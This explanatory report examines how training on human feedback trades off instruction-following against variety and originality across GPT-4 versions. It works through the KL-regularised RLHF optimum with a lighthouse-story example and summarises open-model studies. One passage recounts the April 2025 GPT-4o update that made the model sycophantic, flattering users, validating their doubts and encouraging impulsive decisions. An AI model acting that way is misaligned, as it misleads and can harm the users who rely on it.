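# Instruction-following and creativity across GPT-4 versions: what training on human feedback changes

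## GPT-4's versions and how human feedback trains a model

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released it in March 2023 and followed it with more than a dozen versions over the next two years, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI turns such a model into an assistant by training it on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. This makes the model much better at following instructions, but many users and researchers suspect that it also makes the answers more alike or less original.

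Suppose a user asks ten times for a short story about a lighthouse, each time in a fresh conversation. All ten stories are clean and readable, but they all have a bold title, five paragraphs of similar length and an elderly keeper who lives alone. In most of them, the light saves a ship in a storm. A user who wanted one story would be satisfied, but the ten stories together contain only one or two distinct ideas.

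### One prompt on its way through training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends, so the same prompt can produce different stories. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Ten near-identical stories may therefore result from a low temperature. If they also appear at an ordinary temperature, the model is giving most of the probability to a few plots, and the cause is probably in its training.

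GPT-4's base model has learned only to predict the next word in documents, which were public internet text and material that OpenAI licensed. In such documents, a line like "Write a story about a lighthouse in exactly three paragraphs" often belongs to a list of school assignments, so the base model may well continue with another assignment or a marking scheme. It may also write a story that runs to nine paragraphs. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that a base model can respond to a question in "a wide variety of ways that might be far from a user's intent". Later training is meant to correct this.

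All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the lighthouse prompt, an example would be a decent three-paragraph story, and training raises the probability of each successive word in it. The examples come from people or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). After this stage, the model answers the request instead of extending the list of assignments, and its writing tends to resemble the examples.

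Training by imitation has limits, partly because people can pick the better of two stories more easily than they can write an excellent one. The developer therefore has the model write two answers to the prompt and asks a person to choose. Story A keeps to three paragraphs and ends with a rescue, while Story B is narrated by a gull and runs to four paragraphs. The person picks A. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score, which is higher for the sort of answer people tend to pick. The score is a prediction of human preference, and it reflects the tastes and habits of the people who made the comparisons.

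In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new lighthouse stories, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring stories more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody supplies a correct story, so the language model learns only from the scores. The whole procedure, from human comparisons through the reward model to this last step, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). The term "preference training" covers both approaches.

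A reward model only approximates a human reader's judgment, so a language model trained to maximize its score without limit can end up writing bad answers that score well. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts this penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model, and a weight, β, sets how strongly it counts. If rescue stories score a little higher than gull stories, the reward makes rescue stories more likely, while the penalty keeps the mix closer to what the SFT model would have written. With a small β, the model writes a larger share of rescue stories.

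OpenAI's actual process is more complex than this textbook version. For the first GPT-4, OpenAI added a safety reward during RLHF. A GPT-4 classifier, given instructions but no training examples, judged answers to safety-related prompts. Answers to both permitted and forbidden requests could receive a positive or negative reward, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. By 2025 the reward signals also covered whether answers were correct and helpful, whether they fitted the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave) and whether users liked them. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights.

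### Compliance, variety, originality and quality

This report uses four terms with fixed meanings. *Compliance* is following the user's instructions, including any required format and constraints. *Variety* is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. *Originality* is how unusual an answer is compared with those from people or other models. *Quality* is how good a reader thinks a single answer is.

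Compliance here means following the user's instructions, which is different from obeying the developer's content rules. A model that refuses a forbidden request follows OpenAI's rules but not the user's instruction. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but this figure measures how well the model obeys content rules rather than compliance.

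The four need not rise or fall together. In an invented example, an older and a newer version each receive the prompt "a lighthouse story in exactly three paragraphs, with no dialogue" ten times. Four of the older version's stories meet both conditions, and its ten stories include a ghost story, a letter home and a comedy about a man who sells light bulbs. All ten of the newer version's stories meet both conditions, but nine are about a storm and a rescue. Compliance has risen and variety has fallen. Quality may well have risen too, if readers find each rescue story better written than the average older story.

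Originality is separate from variety. If the newer version had written ten stories narrated by the same gull, its variety would still be low, but each story would count as original as long as few other writers or models think of the gull. Ten quite different stock plots would be varied but unoriginal. A test that scores one answer per prompt can measure originality, compliance and quality, but it can't detect a loss of variety. A human comparison of two stories can't either, because it doesn't record whether the model would write the same story again.

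### The versions and their dates

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other software call them. Most versions there have a date in their names. For example, gpt-4-0314 is the version of 14 March 2023. These dated versions, called snapshots, should stay fixed, because OpenAI promised in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) not to make changes that affect their outputs. An undated name can refer to different versions over time. OpenAI scheduled "gpt-4" to switch from the March snapshot to the June one on 27 June 2023, and "chatgpt-4o-latest" followed whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. A study that names only "GPT-4" may therefore have tested any of several models.

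OpenAI has described its changes to GPT-4 in scattered places and at very different lengths. Its *Changelog* for developers gives dates and a line or two. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo at length at its developer conference in November 2023, then covered the next preview in one paragraph of a post on several products, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). OpenAI announced the April 2024 release on Twitter without an explanatory blog post, as Tech.co's *ChatGPT “More Conversational” After Major GPT-4 Update* pointed out, so the list of improvements comes from press reports such as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's newest GPT-4 upgrade makes it smarter and more conversational*. Microsoft, which resells the models, also covered the launch of GPT-4o in *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover GPT-4.5 and later changes to GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 had its own launch post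 (OpenAI, 2025).

| Version | Date | What OpenAI said had changed | Availability in the API, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | First release; OpenAI called it more reliable and creative than GPT-3.5 and better with nuanced instructions | Off since 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | "More steerable"; OpenAI fine-tuned it to call outside functions | Shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
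| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 6 November 2023 | Newer knowledge, longer inputs, lower price; OpenAI said it did better where instructions need careful following, such as set formats | Off since 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | More thorough; OpenAI meant it to reduce "laziness", or leaving tasks unfinished | Off since 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | Better writing, maths, reasoning and coding, and less verbose, as TechRadar relayed | Shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
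| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | Level with GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, better on images and in other languages, according to Microsoft | Shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 August 2024 | OpenAI listed it as the newest GPT-4o model, beside a feature that holds answers to a developer's data format | Available until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 12 August 2024 | Users tended to prefer it; OpenAI could not say exactly how its answers differed | chatgpt-4o-latest off since 17 February 2026 |
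| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and of memory from earlier conversations | As above |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better suited to its audience | API snapshot of the same date available until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2025 | Training data to June 2024 instead of November 2023; better at science and images; more emoji | chatgpt-4o-latest off since 17 February 2026 |
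| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | OpenAI's largest model to date; broader knowledge, better at following user intent | Off since 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 27 March 2025 | "More intuitive, creative, and collaborative"; better with detailed instructions and formats; fewer emoji | chatgpt-4o-latest off since 17 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI reported large gains over GPT-4o in coding and more reliable use of edit formats | Available until 14 January 2027 |
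| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 25 April 2025 | More proactive, better at science problems | Withdrawn within days |

The shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed the models due on 23 October among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having been shut down on schedule but doesn't confirm it. The list has had errors. At one point it gave two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, in March and October 2026, and a developer reported in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model had already been shut down in March. In ChatGPT, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in February 2026 and set GPT-4.5's retirement for 27 June.

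Only two GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 are still generally available for testing, and only for a few more weeks. OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated capacity for customers who need an older model. Otherwise, comparisons involving the 2023 versions have to rely on answers researchers collected while those models were still running.

### What OpenAI has kept to itself

OpenAI has never published how many rounds of human feedback each version of GPT-4 went through. At the model's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason for secrecy was competition. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that the 98-page technical report (OpenAI, 2023) revealed nothing about the contents of the training set. The report does include a long "system card" on the model's risks and the steps OpenAI took against them. The launch announcement mentions six months of "iteratively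 aligning" the model with lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. The March 2023 snapshot had therefore already been adjusted repeatedly, so it cannot be treated as the first round when counting later ones.

The most detailed account of a later round of training is OpenAI's explanation of a failed update. In April 2025 the update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published its explanation a few days later. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. OpenAI believed that the changes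 together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Even with its training records, OpenAI could not say for certain how each change had contributed, and outsiders who compare two versions from their answers have much less evidence.

According to the same account, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each with new post-training. This is the closest thing to official confirmation of successive feedback rounds, but it does not show how many there were, because post-training also includes SFT and rewards that do not come from people. The release notes list six dated updates over the period, and OpenAI does not say which five it counted. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results for the April 2025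 update, saying the improvements were hard to quantify.

Much more than feedback may have changed between the larger releases. GPT-4 Turbo's training data differed from the original GPT-4's, since its knowledge ran to April 2023 rather than September 2021. Its input limit was 128,000 tokens, up from 8,192 in the standard GPT-4, and its input price was a third as high. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo*, a reference page for developers, presents it as a cheaper, better version of GPT-4. A price cut of that size suggests a smaller or differently built model but does not prove it. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI scaled up both pretraining and post-training. GPT-4.1 has its own number, but Microsoft's *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers* calls it the latest iteration of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not said enough about architecture, size or pretraining data to establish how closely any of these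 models are related.

The idea that successive GPT-4 versions reflect successive rounds of RLHF is an inference from release dates. If stories grew more alike from one version to the next, the cause could be heavier feedback training, new data, a smaller model or a different set of example answers. The March and June 2023 snapshots are the best-matched early pair, because they are three months apart and OpenAI announced no new pretraining data for the second. However, OpenAI did not say that they share a base model, and it had fine-tuned the June version for function calling.

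Comparing a finished GPT-4 with its own base model would be a cleaner test. OpenAI gave access to the base model very selectively, for research, and one contributor to the LessWrong discussion thread *Impressions from base-GPT-4* was still waiting for permission to share the model's output.

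## Why training on human preferences narrows a model's outputs

RLHF has an exact mathematical objective, so researchers can calculate how a perfectly trained model would behave without training one. The probability of each answer would depend on its probability before training, its reward score and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the small β that developers usually choose, a slightly lower score is enough to make an answer rare. The calculation therefore explains why narrowing is likely, but it can't show how much a particular version of GPT-4 narrowed, because real training only approximates this ideal and OpenAI has not published β or the reward scores for any version.

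### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for that answer, and r(y) the answer's reward. The best model under RLHF is the one with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

E[r(y)] is the expected reward, the average score of the model's answers. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and large if the trained model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave.

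Without the penalty, nothing in the objective protects variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the best model would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tied for first place. This would be so even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is

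π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers often leave Z out and write π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

We can check this by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·log π*(y) − β·log π_ref(y) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The term β·log Z is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model can do better.

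Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The size of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. DPO trains toward the same optimum.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can write only four lighthouse plots. The rescue and the ghost story each get a reward of 1.0, the letter home gets 0.8 and the gull's story gets 0.5. With β = 0.1, dividing each reward by β gives 10, 10, 8 and 5, whose exponentials are about 22,026, 22,026, 2,981 and 148. Multiplying each exponential by the plot's starting probability gives 8,811, 6,608, 596 and 15. Dividing each of these numbers by their total gives the plot's new probability.

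| Plot | Reference model | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Ghost story | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Letter home | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.04 | Practically 0 |
| Gull's story | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.001 | Practically 0 |

At β = 0.1, the average reward rises slightly, from 0.91 to 0.99, but the loss of variety is larger. The chance that two new stories share a plot rises from 30% to 47%. The gull narrated one story in ten before training and narrates fewer than one in a thousand after it. The letter home scores only 0.2 less than the rescue, but it falls from one story in five to about one in 27.

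Whether this is a loss depends on why the two plots scored lower. If the letter home and the gull's story lost points for ignoring the requested three paragraphs, training has only improved compliance. The rescue and the ghost story have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of 4 to 3 at every β. Under the formula, then, a model doesn't have to lose variety among answers that follow an instruction. It loses that variety when those answers also receive different rewards, for example because raters like rescues.

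### What repeated rounds do

OpenAI has updated GPT-4o several times, so it matters whether narrowing builds up from one round of training to the next. Suppose that each round takes the previous model as its reference and that the rewards stay the same. After one round, the probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The next round multiplies them by exp(r(y)/β) again, which gives π_ref(y)·exp(2r(y)/β). After n rounds,

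π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(n·r(y)/β)

The result after n rounds is exactly the optimum of a single round with a penalty weight of β/n. In the example, with β = 0.1, the letter home falls from 20% of stories to 3.7% after one round, 0.5% after two and 0.07% after three. The rescue and the ghost story approach 57% and 43%.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the same result for rewards from automatic checks instead of human preferences. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive it for training runs that periodically reset the reference model.

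If every round of training uses the original reference model, the effects do not accumulate across rounds. With the same rewards, the tenth round has the same optimum as the first. If the rewards change, the optimum depends only on the latest ones.

Rewards usually change between rounds because developers collect new comparisons. When each round builds on the last, the rewards from all rounds add up, so a later round can cancel the effect of an earlier one. Suppose the second round scores the four plots 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, perhaps because raters have grown tired of rescues. Every plot then has a total reward of 1.5, and the model returns to its original 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Later rounds therefore narrow the output further only if they keep rewarding similar things.

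Developers of open models have tried both arrangements. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a cycle that repeats the RLHF procedure, with new comparisons of the latest model's answers each time. Each round can start from the SFT model, as the first team to use the method did, or continue from the latest model. Wolf and colleagues warned that continuing may lead to entropy collapse, where the model's probabilities become so concentrated that later rounds can improve it very little. Their experiments ran for four rounds on a small open model, used another model in place of human raters, and tracked reward instead of variety.

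The equivalence between n rounds and β/n holds for ideal optima, but real training can depart from it. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used a judging model to compare its summaries with reference summaries. The trained model's summaries won 62% of the time when the reference model stayed fixed, and 78% when the researchers reset it at intervals. No fixed β did as well as the resets. These results measure quality, so they don't show whether resets narrow a model's outputs more or less than the formula predicts.

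In its account of the GPT-4o updates, OpenAI doesn't say whether each one started from the previous model, an earlier SFT model or something else, or which model served as the reference. The rewards changed in April 2025, when an update added a signal from users' ratings. We therefore can't assume from the formula that a later GPT-4 version has narrower outputs than an earlier one.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

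The worked example used invented rewards, but in RLHF they come from people's choices, and people disagree. Korbak and colleagues noted that pairs of raters agreed on 68% of comparisons in one earlier OpenAI project and 72% in another. A split among raters becomes a gap between rewards, which a small β then greatly magnifies.

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. Under this assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, if a fraction p of raters prefer the first answer, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)). If 60% of raters prefer the rescue to the gull's story, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The RLHF optimum then multiplies the odds in favour of the rescue by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). For β = 0.1, that is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began with the two stories equally likely would write the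 rescue about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the gull's story.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general result for both RLHF and DPO. With two possible answers, the optimal probability of an answer y that a share p of raters prefers is proportional to π_ref(y)·p^(1/β). They reported that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the optimal probability of that answer is 99.9999% at β = 0.1. At β = 1, it would be 80%, the same as its share of the raters' votes.

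The reference model only partly prevents this narrowing. If it produced the gull's story nine times as often as the rescue, the same 60% preference at β = 0.1 would still raise the rescue to about 86% of outputs.

On questions of taste or politics, a minority view can therefore nearly disappear from the output. Slocum and colleagues gave the example of a survey question about reducing income inequality, where 55% of people might choose the most popular of four answers. A model that gave this answer 99% of the time would represent the public poorly. The effect also applies to small choices, such as between two synonyms, where even a slight preference can remove one of the words.

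Amplifying the majority can also be useful. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this is random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the rest choose wrong by mistake, most users would want the correct answer more than 60% of the time. But the reward model is trained only on the votes, so a split caused by carelessness has the same effect on the optimum as one caused by different tastes in fiction.

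### Raters who prefer familiar text

The majority effect depends on a gap in reward, so equally good answers should keep their original proportions. Human raters may change these proportions by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, called this preference typicality bias and considered it a central cause of mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few answers even though many others are as good. They cited psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

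To describe the bias mathematically, they used the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is and divided the reward into two main parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. Since exp(α·log π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), the RLHF optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)·exp(r_true(y)/β)

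Any positive α raises the starting distribution to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. This works somewhat like lowering the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. If the four lighthouse plots are equally good and α equals β, the power is 2. The ratio of 4 : 3 : 2 : 1 becomes 16 : 9 : 4 : 1, and the plots' shares change from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to about 53, 30, 13 and 3%. If three rounds build on one another and repeat the same bias, the power is 4 and the shares become about 72, 23, 5 and 0.3%.

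Typicality bias thus reduces originality as well as variety. It removes plots that were already unusual, even though they are no worse than the rescue plot.

The best evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated how likely each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 and 0.65. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality raised the odds that raters would favour the more typical answer by 42 to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly smaller estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

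These estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The odds are easier to interpret. If a reward model reproduced the bias exactly, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the relative probability of an answer one standard deviation more typical by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. A bias that is barely noticeable in a single comparison could therefore strongly affect the trained model.

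The raters' preference for predictable text may not be a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or organization, and clear prose may also be more predictable, so part of the estimated α could reflect real quality. HelpSteer is a general collection of prompts, so it doesn't show how strong the preference is when raters judge fiction, where readers may want some surprise.

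The same work also ran a broader test of five base models on four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence because the test didn't hold correctness constant, and base models may give good answers a higher probability anyway. People rated only two of the datasets. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in the third, and the fourth mixed several kinds of source.

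If the bias is real, more data won't remove it, because a reward model trained on millions of comparisons would only learn the raters' taste for the familiar more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also makes this point. The developer would have to change the raters' instructions, correct the scores or prompt the finished model differently.

### Why common settings have a single peak

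GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined whether the RLHF optimum gives every high-scoring answer a high probability. They found that with common settings it usually doesn't. Their argument starts from the ratio between any two answers, in which Z cancels out:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

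When two answers' scores differ, a small β makes the reward term dominate. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues described as commonly used, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely before preference training. A reward model gives almost any two stories slightly different scores, so one will nearly always become far more likely than the other.

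When two answers have equal scores, as when correct answers in mathematics all receive a reward of 1, the reward term vanishes and the original ratio of their probabilities remains. Changing β then cannot make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other. The original ratio was only 4 to 3 in the lighthouse example, but the probabilities of two long texts can differ by many orders of magnitude. Equal rewards may therefore still leave a single peak, at the answer the reference model already favoured.

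β determines whether a rare answer with a higher reward becomes more likely than a common one. In one simulation from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and an initial probability of about 1.7%, while a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and an initial probability of about 0.3%. The common answer was more likely when β was above about 0.13, and the rarer one was more likely below that. They were equally likely only at that value, so adjusting β mostly changes which answer is more likely. Swapping the two models inside the KL divergence, which some researchers had expected to preserve more alternatives, doesn't generally solve the problem. The paper's 2026 conference version describes the usual target as one that concentrates on a "single high-reward region".

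They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned the full reward. Over a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The theory doesn't explain why the run settled on 2, because with equal rewards the optimum should preserve the original ratio of ones to twos. A likely reason is that the model learns from its own samples. If a batch happens to contain more twos, training reinforces 2 more often, and the next batch will probably contain even more of them.

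Narrowing was milder in a test with open-ended prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with two standard reinforcement learning methods. The average number of clearly different answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and to 3.88 with the other, both well within the margin of error. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while the wording became more varied. Real training may stop well before reaching the single-peaked optimum.

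### Rewards for single answers

Researchers disagree about which part of the RLHF objective reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Slocum and colleagues attributed the loss to the KL penalty, whereas Korbak and colleagues credited the penalty with preserving variety. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing the expected reward causes the loss, and the penalty only counteracts it.

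The formula supports parts of each position. The KL penalty has two components. One favours high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many answers. The other favours answers to which the reference model gave high probability. Removing the whole penalty would make the narrowing worse, so the penalty can't be the original cause. But β controls both components, so a developer who raises it to gain variety also pulls the model back towards the reference model, including its failures to follow instructions. Slocum and colleagues objected mainly to this coupling. Ackermann and colleagues noted that some recent training recipes for tasks with rule-based rewards leave the penalty out.

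The reward model scores one answer at a time, so the expected reward doesn't account for variety. Ten copies of a rescue story that scores 1.0 have an average of 1.0, and so do ten different stories that each score 1.0. Replacing one of the ten copies with a different story that scores 0.9 lowers the average to 0.99, even though a user who wanted a choice of ideas would probably prefer the mixed set. Human comparisons of two stories don't measure the variety of a set either, so the reward model can't learn to reward variety from them.

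### What the theory leaves open

These conclusions depend on the reward, β and the reference model, all of which a developer can change, so training on human feedback does not inevitably narrow a model's outputs.

A reward for originality could reverse the effect. In the lighthouse example, the gull's story has a reward of 0.5, and its probability falls almost to zero at β = 0.1. With a reward of about 1.14, it would be as likely as the rescue, even though it started out a quarter as likely. A small β magnifies every difference in reward, so even a modest bonus for unusual answers can make them likely again. OpenAI described its March 2025 update to GPT-4o as more creative. If raters or reward signals favoured unusual writing in that round, we would expect a shift towards such writing for the same reason.

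A larger β would preserve more of the model's original variety but lower its average reward. At β = 1, the gull's story keeps 7% of the total, and the average reward is about 0.93 instead of 0.99. Part of that loss may come from the model following instructions less well.

Finally, the optimum takes its starting proportions from the reference model, which is usually the SFT model, not the base model. If imitating example answers has already made nine in ten stories about a rescue, equal rewards will preserve that ratio. This earlier training can increase or reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* includes cases in which a model's answers were more varied than the target data and fine-tuning brought them closer to it.

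## Which training stage loses variety in open models

OpenAI has not released the intermediate versions of GPT-4, so outsiders can't test the model as it was between SFT and preference training. Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see where variety falls. Their experiments show losses at both SFT and preference training, but the stage with the larger loss varies by model. Differences in training data and in how variety is measured each explain part of this variation.

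### How RLHF came under suspicion

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse in language models spread in 2022 because of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. When users asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. Answers from davinci, an older base model, were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more common. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 often replied that there was no one answer. Researchers who described this behaviour online blamed RLHF because they mistakenly thought the model had been trained with it, a mistake that OpenAI's own descriptions had encouraged.

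OpenAI's documentation later showed that the company had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT. The model learned to imitate human-written answers, as well as model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Raters therefore helped select some of the examples, but reinforcement learning played no direct part in the training. The comparison with davinci was also flawed, because text-davinci-002 came from a different base model.

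In early 2023, other researchers repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the preference for 97 disappeared. Across several prompts, the base model did not consistently spread its choices more evenly than the trained models. The researchers knew of no strong reason why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. If anything, they expected it to cause less, because SFT usually has no KL penalty.

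However, this rebuttal measured only how evenly the model spread its probability over the next token. A model can have many likely next words and still tell the same story every time. When OpenAI researchers trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The wording could still vary, so a test of single tokens might have missed the problem. ChatGPT users likewise complained that it wrote nearly all its poems in rhyming four-line stanzas, even when they asked for something else.

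### SFT and RLHF from the same starting point

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the two methods directly. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open base model, to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one version with SFT alone, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They trained another by starting from the SFT version and applying RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons and a β of 0.05. Each version then wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 posts at temperature 1.

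The researchers measured variety in three ways. The first counted distinct word sequences to capture variety in wording. The second calculated the average distance between the summaries' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The third used a separate model to judge whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted one another.

On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much more alike than the SFT model's. The third measure showed no clear difference. When Kirk and colleagues compared summaries of different posts, the RLHF model's were still less varied, but by a much smaller margin.

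They also had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's scoring alone therefore can't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike, which points to the reinforcement learning step.

RLHF also had clear benefits. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model wrote better summaries than the SFT model, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, though neither model had trained on news articles. Kirk and colleagues also tested existing models trained to follow general instructions. On unfamiliar requests with several steps, the RLHF version's quality fell much less than the SFT version's. On easier unfamiliar requests, the quality of both fell by similar amounts.

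In early tests of these instruction-following models, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on the longer answers that RLHF models tend to write. This work's evidence for a trade-off between compliance and variety therefore comes from separate tasks, with variety falling in summarization and compliance improving on general instructions.

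When Kirk and colleagues raised β, both quality and variety within a prompt fell, although theory predicts that a larger β preserves more variety. Their training may have stopped far from the theoretical optimum. Whatever the reason, a developer can't count on a stronger penalty to restore variety.

Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model's variety, so their results don't show whether SFT had already removed more than RLHF did.

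### The data used at each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, included the base model. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose training data is public too, all with seven billion parameters. Besides the base model, these came from three lineages:

- **Think** had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning.
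- **Instruct** went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
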